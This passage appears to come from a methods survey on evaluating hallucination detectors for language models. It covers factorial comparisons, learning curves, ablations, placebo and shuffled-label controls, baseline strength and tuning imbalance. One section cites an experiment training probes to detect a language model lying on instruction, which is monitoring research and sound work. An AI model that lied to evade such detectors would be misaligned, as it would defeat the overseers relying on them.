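For methods that train a model to hallucinate less, the corresponding test changes the training objective but keeps the base model and examples the same. *Semantic Entropy Probes* mentions two kinds of such methods: preference training for factual accuracy, and fine-tuning that matches a model's stated confidence to how often it is right. A model that learns to express doubt may decline more questions, while one that learns to prefer true answers may attempt as many as before.

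The comparison of PPO and DPO on identical preference pairs shows that the algorithm can change a truthfulness score, though the direction of the change depended on the dataset. It doesn't establish that an objective designed for factual accuracy beats an ordinary one. Showing that would require giving both objectives the same questions and answers, and finding that the gain remains when the two models refuse equally often.

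## Comparisons that separate the method from data, model size and computation

Choosing between the three views is hard partly because few papers run enough combinations of method, data and model to show how much of a gain comes from each. The smallest experiment that can show this has four runs.

### The two-by-two design

Suppose a paper introduces a new probe together with a new training set. It reports an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the old probe trained on the old data. The researchers then train both probes on both datasets and get these (invented) scores:

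| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| New method | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The total gain is 0.11. The new data alone add 0.08 and the new method alone adds 0.02. The remaining 0.01 is the interaction:

interaction = 0.81 − 0.78 − 0.72 + 0.70 = 0.01

The method's share of the gain depends on which change we make first. If we change the data first, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and changing the method then raises it to 0.81, so the method's share is 0.03. If we change the method first, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.72, and changing the data then raises it to 0.81, so the method's share is 0.02 and the data's share is 0.09. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two gives 0.025 for the method and 0.085 for the data, which add up to the full gain of 0.11.

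This average is called the Shapley value, and it comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it to split a decade of progress in image recognition among computation, data and algorithms, and found that algorithms had contributed about as much as computation. The paper applied it to a fitted statistical model because nobody had run every old algorithm with every amount of data.

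Switching to the new method gains 0.03 for someone who already has the new data and 0.02 for someone who doesn't. The average matches neither gain, so the four scores are more useful than the two shares.

The order barely matters in this example because the interaction is small. It matters much more in an experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained probes to recognize replies in which a language model was lying on instruction, and varied the number of training transcripts, the size of the probe and how much of the model's internals it could read. These are their approximate average AUROCs over four models (the 0.73 follows from the gain they report for extra transcripts):

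| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Reading a hidden layer raises the score by 0.19 with few transcripts and by 0.08 with many. The interaction is about −0.11, so the gains from reading the hidden layer and from adding transcripts partly overlap. Part of the interaction is a ceiling effect, because a score of 0.92 can't rise by more than 0.08. Two teams using different numbers of transcripts could run honest ablations on this task and get estimates of the gain from activation access that differ by more than a factor of two.

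### Eight cells, and the one to run first

If the new paper also uses a larger model, there are eight combinations. Here are the earlier scores with a second invented row:

| Base model | Old method, old data | Old method, new data | New method, old data | New method, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, small | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| New, large | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The paper would report a rise from 0.70 to 0.85. The three changes can be made in six different orders, and averaging each change's contribution over all six attributes about 0.087 of the rise to the data, 0.047 to the model and 0.017 to the method.

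Few teams will run all eight combinations of method, data and model, especially if each one means training a large model. They already have the old published score (0.70) and their own new one (0.85). If they can run only one more, it should be the old method with the new data and the new model. That combination scores 0.84 here, so the method accounts for 0.01 of the 0.15 gain. Running the new method with the old data and the old model (0.72) would show that the method can work without the other changes, but not how much of the 0.85 depends on it.

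A team that runs only the recommended extra cell can't detect an interaction, though. In the table, for example, the method adds 0.03 on the small model with the new data but only 0.01 on the large one.

Li's study of post-training algorithms shows how an untested combination of model size and training procedure limits a conclusion. Its best-known result is that the algorithms' ranking reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but a change in training procedure could also explain the reversal. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, whereas the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. To check whether LoRA mattered, Li repeated three of the algorithms with it at 3 billion parameters. Accuracy changed by 0.3 points for training on correct solutions, by 1.6 points for DPO and not at all for SimPO.

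Li's 2×2 factorial is missing one of its four cells because the hardware couldn't do full training at 7 billion parameters. The other three cells show that the ranking under strict marking reverses with size when LoRA is used at both sizes. Li concedes in the body of the paper that whether it would reverse without LoRA is unknown, yet the abstract says the factorial confirms that scale drives the reversal rather than LoRA. That conclusion assumes that LoRA makes as little difference at 7 billion parameters as at 3 billion. The study's main finding, that the effects of training choices change with size, gives reason to doubt this assumption.

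### What has to match

Comparing two neighbouring cells isolates the effect of the method only if nothing else differs between them. Labels are the easiest thing to get wrong: both methods should get the same number of labelled examples, including any used to choose a threshold, a layer or the direction of a score. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how benchmarks shape detection results, notes that uncertainty scores usually need labelled data to set their threshold, though not for training. It asks papers to state where the supervision came from, how they calibrated the detector and how they combined scores for parts of an answer into one.

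The labels used for training must also come from the same source across the methods compared, and that source should be separate from the one used for scoring. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), preference training on 21,000 pairs cut a model's hallucination rate by 55.9%, to 37.7%. But the pairs and the training data for the detector used for scoring both came from HaluEval, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever this detector flags. The paper acknowledges the overlap and calls the result a co-evaluation rather than a fully held-out test.

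Detectors should be compared using the same version of the base model, with the same prompt, stored answers and numerical precision. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed their models to 4 bits per weight so that the largest would fit in memory, but on TruthfulQA they had to run Qwen3 32B at 8 bits because the 4-bit version produced invalid activations. Detectors that read the same 8-bit activations are still comparable with each other, but differences between Qwen3 32B and the other eleven models are harder to interpret because the precision also differs.

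The natural measure of computation is the number of model calls per answer. If a new detector samples ten answers and the old one samples five, the old one should also get ten. Some detectors can't use extra calls, such as a probe that reads a single answer. In that case, the best option is to plot each detector's score against the computation it uses and see whether any detector does as well with less. One-time computation counts too, such as running a judge model to label thousands of training answers.

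A new method and its baselines should also get the same number of tuning trials. In his master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) proposed a detector that encodes every layer of a language model and learns how much weight to give each. He rebuilt four older designs from the same small neural network, so that they differed from his only in how they used the layers. But he tried 130 versions of his own design and only five of each older design. His chosen version had an F1 score of 0.82 on HaluEval when he selected it, compared with 0.78 for the best older design. When he retrained it for the next experiment, it scored 0.79.

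### Score against training-set size

A matched comparison at one data size can still mislead, because a different method may do better at another size. A better test trains both methods on increasing numbers of examples, scores them on a fixed test set and compares how their scores change. The invented AUROCs below compare an old method with three possible alternatives.

| Labelled examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
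|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| New method, parallel curve | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| New method, converging curve | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| New method, crossing curve | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

If the curves are parallel, the method adds the same amount at every data size in this range, so the method and data size don't interact there. This pattern best supports crediting the gain to method design. If the curves converge, the method reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't raise the eventual score. That is valuable to a hospital with 100 labelled answers but of little use to a company with 10,000. Curves also converge when both methods approach a ceiling set by errors in the test labels, so convergence well below 1.0 doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

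If the curves cross, a team can make either method look better by choosing the number of training examples. The last method in the table is 0.05 worse with 100 examples and 0.05 better with 10,000. The curves are likely to cross when the new method has many more weights to fit, since it needs more examples before the extra weights help.

Readers can also express the gap as the extra data the old method would need to match the new one. The old method in the table gains 0.07 each time the data grow tenfold, so a constant lead of 0.03 is worth about 2.7 times as many labels. Readers can then estimate what those labels would cost. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, apply the same idea to computation, measuring how much less of it a new way of training language models needs to match an old one. The saving depends on the performance level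 being matched. Moving from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level and 29 at a better one.

Learning curves for hallucination detectors have very different shapes. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection* retrained DeBERTa, a small language model, on increasingly large portions of HaluEval. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) did much the same with a probe that takes as input summaries of a model's internals, computed with formulas borrowed from physics.

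| Detector | Training examples | Score on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 2,100 | F1 0.01 |
| | 5,300 | F1 0.70 |
| | 50% of the set | F1 0.82 |
| | 21,000 | F1 0.95 |
| Probe on summary features | 100 | AUROC 0.84 |
| | All | AUROC 0.86 |

The probe nearly reaches its best performance with 100 labels, whereas DeBERTa's F1 is still only 0.01 with 2,100. That is much worse than guessing, which would give about 0.5 if half the answers were hallucinated. DeBERTa was probably labelling almost every answer correct, so its ranking of the answers may have been better than the F1 suggests. The paper concludes that about 5,000 examples are enough for a usable detector and that returns diminish afterwards. The gain per example does shrink, but each of the last two doublings of the data still added 0.12 or 0.13, and the curve hadn't flattened at the largest training size.

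We can't tell where the two curves would cross because one paper reports F1 and the other AUROC. But a comparison at 2,000 labels would very likely favour the probe, and one at 21,000 might not.

Interpreting a flat learning curve requires repeated runs. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), which detects hallucinations in models that describe images, reports an AUROC of 0.936 with 50 labelled tokens per class and 0.956 with 500. The standard deviation over seeds and test subsets is about 0.026, larger than the 0.020 rise. A flat curve may also mean only that the task is easy. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored above 0.96 with 100 examples and improved little with more, but their classifier identifies which words of a source the model used in its answer rather than detecting false answers.

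#### A gap between benchmarks that may be a gap in size

A data-size curve would help explain a result in Preiß's thesis. His detector scored 0.79 on HaluEval, 0.66 on TruthfulQA and 0.65 on ReFact, a set of science answers with hidden false facts. Preiß suggests that the higher score on HaluEval may be due to its 10,000 samples, since TruthfulQA has 817 and ReFact 1,001. He also says he chose the design using HaluEval and may have overfitted to it.

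Testing this would take little computation. The detector would be trained on a random HaluEval subset as large as the TruthfulQA training set, then scored on the same HaluEval test answers as before. If F1 falls from 0.79 to around 0.66, training set size is enough to explain the gap. If F1 stays near 0.79, the cause is something else about HaluEval, and its telltale wording would be an obvious candidate.

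The ReFact score shouldn't be part of this comparison. Nine of the ten training runs failed so badly that Preiß discarded them, and the remaining one seems to have learned nothing either. He reports that acting on its warnings lowered accuracy by 3.01 percentage points. A detector that flags every item reverses every verdict it checks, and it would produce this loss if the original verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time. Its F1 would then be 2 × 0.485 / 1.485, or 0.65, which is the score he reports. The F1 from flagging every item differs between benchmarks, so a score of 0.65 can reflect real learning on one and no learning on another.

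### What ablations miss

Most papers use ablations instead of a factorial design, and measure each component's contribution by how much the score drops when it is removed. This measure is flawed in several ways.

Removing part of a method in an ablation also removes parameters. A probe that reads four layers, for example, loses a quarter of its inputs when one layer is removed, along with whatever was special about that layer. For probes on activations, extra capacity seems to add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared a linear probe with a small neural network on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their scores never differed by more than 0.01. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues more broadly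 that much of the complexity of recent detectors is unnecessary when they are compared with a logistic regression that penalizes large weights. So capacity is a poor explanation for a large gain by a probe, but it could explain an ablation result of 0.01 or 0.02.

Removing inputs can also raise a score. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained probes on random subsets of the neurons in one layer of a language model that answered medical questions. AUROC rose as the subsets grew to roughly 300 to 750 neurons, then declined. An informative part could therefore look harmful in an ablation only because the probe already had too many inputs for its training data.

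A system with a part removed needs as many tuning trials as the full system had. Teams usually choose the learning rate, penalty and layer for the full system, then reuse those settings for the reduced one. If other settings would suit the reduced system better, its score is too low and the comparison overstates the removed part's contribution.

Ablations are hardest to interpret when parts are redundant. Suppose a detector scores 0.85 with parts A and B and 0.75 with neither. If either part alone is enough to reach 0.85, removing just one changes nothing, so the ablation table shows no contribution from either, although together they add 0.10. If the parts work only as a pair, removing either one lowers the score to 0.75. The table then shows a contribution of 0.10 for each part, and these sum to 0.20, twice the actual gain.

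Activations probably contain redundant information. The random subsets in *Readable but Not Controllable* nearly match the best score, so information about hallucination must be spread over many neurons, and removing any one group leaves many others that can replace it. Gundlach and colleagues measured a similar overlap among improvements to language model training. They tested several well-known improvements separately and multiplied the savings in computation, which gave a factor of 21.7. Combining all of the improvements in one system reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9. A factorial design (both parts, only A, only B, neither) exposes such overlaps and needs one more run than the usual ablation of two parts.

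### Placebo controls

A control can replace a part of the method with something equally large that can't do that part's job, just as medical trials compare a drug with a placebo instead of no pill.

One good placebo for a set of input features is to give each answer the features of another, randomly chosen answer. This keeps the number and range of inputs the same, but they no longer carry information about the answer being judged. If the score doesn't drop, the features helped only by making the model larger.

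A paper that claims to have found the neurons that signal hallucination should compare them with the same number of neurons picked at random from the same layer. Random neurons can also carry information about hallucination, so this control tests the selection, not whether the layer contains the information. A comparison with activations from a copy of the language model with random weights would test whether the information comes from the model's training.

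#### Shuffled labels

Another control is to randomly shuffle the labels among the answers before training the detector. The labels then have no relation to the answers, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this 30 times for every result above 0.85.

The shuffled-label check is most useful if it repeats the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer. A team that picks the best of 30 layers by their test scores will get more than the chance score of 0.5 even with shuffled labels, and the excess estimates how much the search inflates a score. But the check can't detect whether a probe relies on wording instead of truth. Shuffling breaks the link between labels and wording as well as the link between labels and truth, so a probe that only recognizes ChatGPT's style will pass.

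#### Control tasks

The best-known control for probes comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations shows that the model represents grammar, or only that the probe learned the task by itself. For their control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "dog" might be tag 12 in every sentence. The activations can't contain this invented rule, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

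| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate. But the large network does almost as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the language model, and its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe may come entirely from memorization. Dropout, the most popular way to limit memorization in such networks, didn't reliably help. Using fewer hidden units did help, as did training on fewer examples for part-of-speech tagging.

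Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on the first layer of ELMo were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to recognize. Comparing layers by their AUROC for hallucination carries the same risk.

This control needs some adapting for hallucination detection. It relies on words recurring, which lets a probe memorize a word's random tag in training and use it in testing. Most answers don't recur, so any probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 if each answer were given its own random label. The labels have to be assigned by something that does recur, such as the topic of the question, the length of the answer or the model that wrote it.

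*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to check whether its probes' AUROC depends on more than an activation's position. The probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to a right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can exploit position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

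A hallucination study could control for answer length by sorting the answers into groups of similar length, shuffling the labels within each group and retraining the probe. The retrained probe's score shows how well it can do using length alone. If the original probe scores higher, only the difference is evidence that it uses anything else.

Low selectivity doesn't always discredit a probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe is the language model itself with a learned prompt. It reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another experiment in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the result to the control's assumption that the probe does all the memorizing. A pretrained model may be good at learning arbitrary rules, so part of the control score may reflect the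 model's ability rather than the probe's. Selectivity is therefore more reliable for comparing probes of the same kind on different activations than for comparing very different designs.

### What the ablations of one detector can establish

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to predict from the activations of one intermediate layer whether a model's answer is correct. This detector is unrelated to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe of the same name. It can use the question alone, before the model answers, or the question and answer together. Trained on labels from GPT-4o, it had a higher AUROC than both HaloScope and semantic entropy in 10 of 12 combinations of three models and four question sets. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, it scored 0.940, compared with 0.865 for HaloScope and 0.785 for semantic entropy.

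They attribute the gain to the intermediate layers, proposing that these layers contain information about the model's uncertainty that is lost near the end of the network, where the model computes its next word. Three ablations bear on this explanation.

For the layer ablation, they trained a separate detector on every layer of Qwen2.5 7B. The AUROC on WebQuestions, one of the question sets, peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 4B also peaked before their last layers. Labels, model and detector were the same each time, so this matched comparison supports the claim that an intermediate layer is better for this detector. It doesn't explain the lead over HaloScope, because the researchers gave HaloScope its best layer too. The paper's introduction describes HaloScope as a final-layer method, but the paper's table of methods lists it as using middle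 layers.

The layer ablation also can't show that the last layers have lost the information. It may still be there in a form that is harder for the detector to use, and a control task would be a first step toward distinguishing these possibilities. The score for that dataset in the main results, 0.877, is the highest point on the layer curve. The paper doesn't state which answers the researchers used to choose the layer. If they used the test answers, some of the lead over semantic entropy, which has no layer to choose, comes from choosing the best-scoring layer.

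For the size ablation, they applied the detector to Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and concluded that the method benefits from larger models. As model size increased, AUROC was stable on WebQuestions and rose on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. But they show no results for other detectors at 14 or 32 billion parameters, so a detector such as HaloScope might have improved at least as much.

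Their largest gain from size, 12.7 points on MMLU-Pro, is in a different measure, the model's average accuracy on the answers that remain as the detector rejects more and more of the doubtful ones. A detector that rejects answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged, so its score equals the model's ordinary accuracy. The measure therefore rises whenever the model gets better at the exam, even if the detector doesn't improve. The underlying accuracy figures are also uncertain, since the paper gives Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7% in one place and 85.7% in another.

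The architecture ablation is the most informative of the three because the effect was small. Replacing a plain network with a small transformer raised AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.008. The lead over HaloScope on that dataset is 0.074, so the transformer can't be the main reason for the lead.

That leaves the labels as the most likely explanation for the gain. GPT-4o labelled about 31,000 TriviaQA answers, including any later held out for testing, while HaloScope is designed to work without labels and semantic entropy uses none. The paper doesn't vary the number of labels, include a shuffled-label control or report the spread over seeds. The most useful missing comparison is a logistic regression trained on the same layer with the same labels. If it came within 0.01 of the full detector's score, as the experiments with linear probes suggest it might, the paper's result would show how much the labels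 help but would be weak evidence for a new method.

Some of the baseline numbers need checking too. HaloScope has the same AUROC for Qwen as for Gemma on two datasets (85.84% and 77.56%). Scores for two different models are very unlikely to match to four digits twice, so one of the rows probably contains a copying error. For Gemma on one of those datasets, the new detector's lead is only 0.002.

### Is equal data fair to a method built for unlabelled data?

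The developers of a label-free method could object that each method should get the data it was made for, rather than equal data. HaloScope decomposes the activations of unlabelled answers, which anyone who runs a language model can collect in large numbers, and fits a small network to the result. Supplying it with labels removes the problem it was designed to solve, and cutting its unlabelled answers down to the number of labelled ones a probe receives takes away its one advantage.

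The reply is that hardly anyone is limited to zero labels. The flattest curve above reaches 0.84 with 100 labelled answers, and a person could check 100 short answers in a day or two. If a label-free detector beats other label-free detectors but loses to a probe with 100 labels, its win matters to few users. The developers can answer that those labels may stop being useful when the model or the subject changes, whereas unlabelled answers are always available. Both sides have a point, and I think they disagree mostly about what "equal" refers to. Both methods should have the same pool available, with every label and every unlabelled answer counted, and each may ignore what it can't use.

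Such an experiment would vary both kinds of data, for instance by combining 0, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 labels with 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 unlabelled answers from the same model. The old probe should also have a simple way to use the unlabelled answers. It could train on the labelled answers, label the unlabelled ones it is most confident about, and train again. Any labelled examples that HaloScope needs to choose a layer or threshold would count towards the same label total.

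The row with no labels would show whether HaloScope improves as unlabelled answers accumulate. If it scores the same with 1,000 as with 100,000, its strength comes from something other than using unlabelled data. The other rows would show how many labels an ordinary probe needs to outperform it. If 30 are enough, the objection to equal data matters little in practice. If it takes thousands, treating the label-free method as a separate category is justified.

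Another two-by-two comparison would show whether any advantage comes from the training labels or the classifier. Some label-free detectors, such as MIND, create their own training labels and fit a classifier to them. Researchers could train MIND's classifier and an ordinary probe's classifier, each once on MIND's labels and once on the same number of true labels. If the ordinary classifier does as well as MIND's when both are trained on MIND's labels, the contribution is a way of making training data, and MIND's classifier is replaceable.

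## How strong the competing methods must be

A reported gain is the difference between two scores, so it can come from a weak competing method as easily as from a good new one. Matching the data, models and computation doesn't prevent this if the older method was poor to begin with, badly tuned or incorrectly reimplemented.

### Answer length as a competitor

Trivial baselines are the easiest competitors to add, and answer length is the most studied of them. *The Illusion of Progress* tested three versions: the length of the answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The AUROCs below are averages over three question sets, using labels from a judge model. The prompt contained five example questions with very short answers.

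| Detector | Sampled answers needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | None | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The best length measure for each model comes within 0.022 of semantic entropy on Llama and 0.019 on Mistral. But this comparison chooses the measure for each model after the scores are known, and variation in length is the best of the three on Llama and the worst on Mistral. Mean length, if chosen in advance, would trail by 0.052 on Llama. Without the example answers in the prompt, the best length measure trails by 0.080 on Llama and 0.067 on Mistral. Mean length and variation in length also need the same ten samples as semantic entropy, so they avoid only the step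 that groups answers by meaning.

Santilli and colleagues seem to contradict this, because length ranked last among their detectors when judge models supplied the labels. The two papers share one model (Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3) and three question sets, but they differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

The first is the length measure. Santilli and colleagues counted the tokens or characters of a single answer, which is the weakest of the three measures on Llama in the table above. On that measure, the papers' results nearly agree for Llama, where length beats only LogDet among the six detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*. They still disagree for Mistral, where length beats perplexity by 0.058.

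The prompts differ too. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". A full sentence usually repeats part of the question, so its length depends heavily on how the question is worded. When the prompt asks for a word or two, an unsure model's answer can stand out because it adds explanations. Santilli and colleagues also gave the model the source passage for SQuAD questions, while *The Illusion of Progress* had it answer from memory. They also included SimpleQA and three models that the other paper didn't test.

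Refusals may matter as well, since *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. With the short examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, up from 139 without them. Those refusals make up about 27% of its hallucinations on that set. A refusal is normally a sentence, and a correct answer in the style of the examples is a word or two. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, the AUROC of answer length on NQ-Open (0.686) would split into

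0.686 = 0.27 × 1.0 + 0.73 × 0.57

Length would then score only 0.57 on answers that Llama actually got wrong. Llama's results fit this explanation, because adding the examples raised the score of answer length on NQ-Open and SQuAD, where refusals became common, and lowered it on TriviaQA, where they stayed rare. Mistral's results don't fit, because the score on TriviaQA rose from 0.673 to 0.729 even though Mistral refused only 11 questions.

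Researchers could settle most of this with a small experiment that runs the shared Mistral model on the shared questions with both prompts, computes all three length measures, and scores them with and without refusals. Until then, neither "length is nearly as good as semantic entropy" nor "length is the worst detector" holds as a general statement. Researchers should compare any new detector with all three measures on the detector's own test answers. If the detector is trained, they should also compare it with a classifier trained on length with the same labels.

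### Why similar scores don't imply the same signal

Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of their text-only control's, a threshold they chose because it exceeds the typical uncertainty of a score in their experiments. A gap that small is a reason to doubt that the detector is better than the control. They also conclude that the detector exploits the same differences in wording, but similar scores don't show this.

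Two detectors can have equal scores and make different mistakes. Suppose that each detector's scores follow a bell curve for correct answers and another of equal width for hallucinations, with the centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If two such detectors err independently, the best combination of them has a separation of

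d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a d of 0.95, so combining two independent detectors that each score 0.75 gives an AUROC of 0.83. Combining two copies of the same signal still gives 0.75. The two detectors have equal separate scores in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by comparing those scores.

A detector that depends heavily on a surface feature can also pass this rule. If length scores 0.75, a new detector that scores 0.81 passes, but it could be an optimal combination of length and one independent signal that would score only 0.71 by itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu acknowledge this second problem but not the first.

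Their own results show how arbitrary the cut-off can be. The control scores 0.69 on TruthfulQA, and the rule as written passes SAPLMA at 0.751 but flags DRIFT at 0.729, although they call the two methods statistically indistinguishable.

### Testing what a detector adds

A better test asks whether the detector improves predictions that already use the surface features. It takes four steps.

1. Divide the answers into two parts, keeping all answers to the same question together.
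2. On the first part, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from surface features alone, such as length, word overlap with the source and the number of names.
3. Fit a second regression with the same features plus the detector's score.
4. Compare the two regressions on the second part.

If the second regression predicts held-out labels better, the detector carries information that the listed features lack. In the example above, the added signal raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 in the independent case and leaves it at 0.75 in the other. Researchers should also report how well the detector's score predicts the labels alone, to show whether adding the surface features improves the prediction.

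The regression needs to allow for a nonlinear effect of length, for instance with separate weights for short, medium and long answers. Otherwise a detector whose scores have such a relationship with length could seem to add new information. A trained detector must also produce its scores for step 3 on answers it didn't see in training, because its scores on training answers look too accurate and the regression would give them too much weight.

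The test covers only the features on the list. A probe that recognizes phrases ChatGPT often uses will greatly improve the predictions of a regression that uses only length. For supplied-answer benchmarks, the list should therefore include a classifier trained on the words of the answers. A detector can also improve the predictions by predicting the labelling rule's mistakes, so the test can't replace good labels.

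In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results, MIND, HaloScope, semantic entropy probes and a self-verification prompt all score 0.67 on HaluBench, although they have little in common. That may be a coincidence, or all four scores may depend on something simple such as length, so such a test is needed here.

### A word-counting detector for written reasoning

Some newer detectors read the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these detectors use that reasoning. The FORCE test replaces the final answer in every response with the true one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The REMOVE test deletes the steps that announce the answer. Each response keeps its original label in both tests, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should still work.

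The paper that introduced TRACT, a hallucination scorer, compared it with seven existing detectors on five models and four benchmarks of logic, science, mathematics and causal reasoning. TRACT doesn't need a second language model or access to activations. It combines 11 simple counts over ten sampled responses, including question marks, words per step, growth in hedging words such as "perhaps", and how much vocabulary the responses share.

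Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, TRACT averages an AUROC of 0.67 under FORCE and 0.68 under REMOVE, while the best competitor averages 0.57 and 0.60. TRACT has the highest score in 17 of the 20 combinations under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. A paper that credits its gain to a complex way of reading a model's reasoning should therefore compare it with a method as simple as TRACT.

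The results are less damaging to the older detectors than they look. Two of them, one based on repeated answers and one on semantic entropy, score exactly 0.50 under FORCE in every combination. That is unavoidable if they compare final answers, because FORCE makes all ten the same. A detector designed to judge the final answer can reasonably use it. Doing so is a flaw only in a detector presented as assessing the reasoning, such as RACE, which falls from 0.76 under FORCE to 0.55 under REMOVE for one model on the logic benchmark. FORCE may even have helped RACE there, because RACE checks whether the reasoning and answer agree, and when the true answer is pasted in, a mismatch shows that the reasoning went wrong.

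TRACT's stability is weak evidence that it assesses reasoning. It discards the announcement steps before counting anything, so the edits barely change its input. A detector that counted only the words in the reasoning would be just as stable, and none of the seven competitors is a plain length baseline. The last remaining step may also contain the model's answer, as in "so x = 12", and one of TRACT's counts is disagreement between the last steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe their tests as necessary checks, not proof that a detector verifies logic.

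They also ran a version of the added-value test on unedited responses, combining TRACT with each competitor in a cross-validated logistic regression. The best combination beat TRACT alone by 0.05 to 0.20, depending on the model, and they conclude that TRACT complements the other detectors. But this gain measures what the competitor adds, and they would have to compare the combination with the competitor alone to measure what TRACT adds. On Amazon's Nova Pro, TRACT averages 0.59 and the best combination 0.79. If the two signals were independent, the bell-curve formula would put the competitor alone at about 0.78, so TRACT would add roughly 0.01.

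### The gain from extra tuning

Researchers tend to tune their own method more than its competitors. Suppose the scores from different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best of five settings then beats the mean score by 0.023, the best of 20 by 0.037, and the best of 100 by 0.050. A team that tries 20 settings for its own probe and runs the old probe once can expect to report a gain of 0.037 even if the two designs are equally good.

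The search in Preiß's thesis was unequal, with 130 versions against five. With that imbalance, a standard deviation of 0.02 would produce a lead of about 0.029 over any one of the older designs. Preiß found a lead of 0.04.

A new method can lead an old one because only the new method's settings were searched. If the settings' scores differ only by chance, the lead will disappear on new test answers. If some settings really are better, the lead will persist, but the old method might have gained as much from the same search. Choosing settings on separate validation answers removes most of the lead that comes from chance, but it doesn't correct for the search the old method didn't get.

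Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report this. Instead of one best score, a paper gives the expected best validation score after 1, 2, 3 and more random trials. No extra runs are necessary, because the calculation reuses the scores from the search:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of trials that scored at or below (or strictly below) v. If four trials scored 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.80, the expected best score is 0.74 for one trial, 0.76 for two and 0.78 for four. The last value is lower than the 0.80 that the four trials reached because the formula can draw the same trial more than once. The estimate is therefore somewhat low when n is close to the number of trials.

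The curves can show that the better method depends on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a logistic regression and a small neural network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The regression had the higher expected score up to about ten trials, after which the network did. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a later analysis of the proposal, also warns that researchers with different tuning budgets can reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

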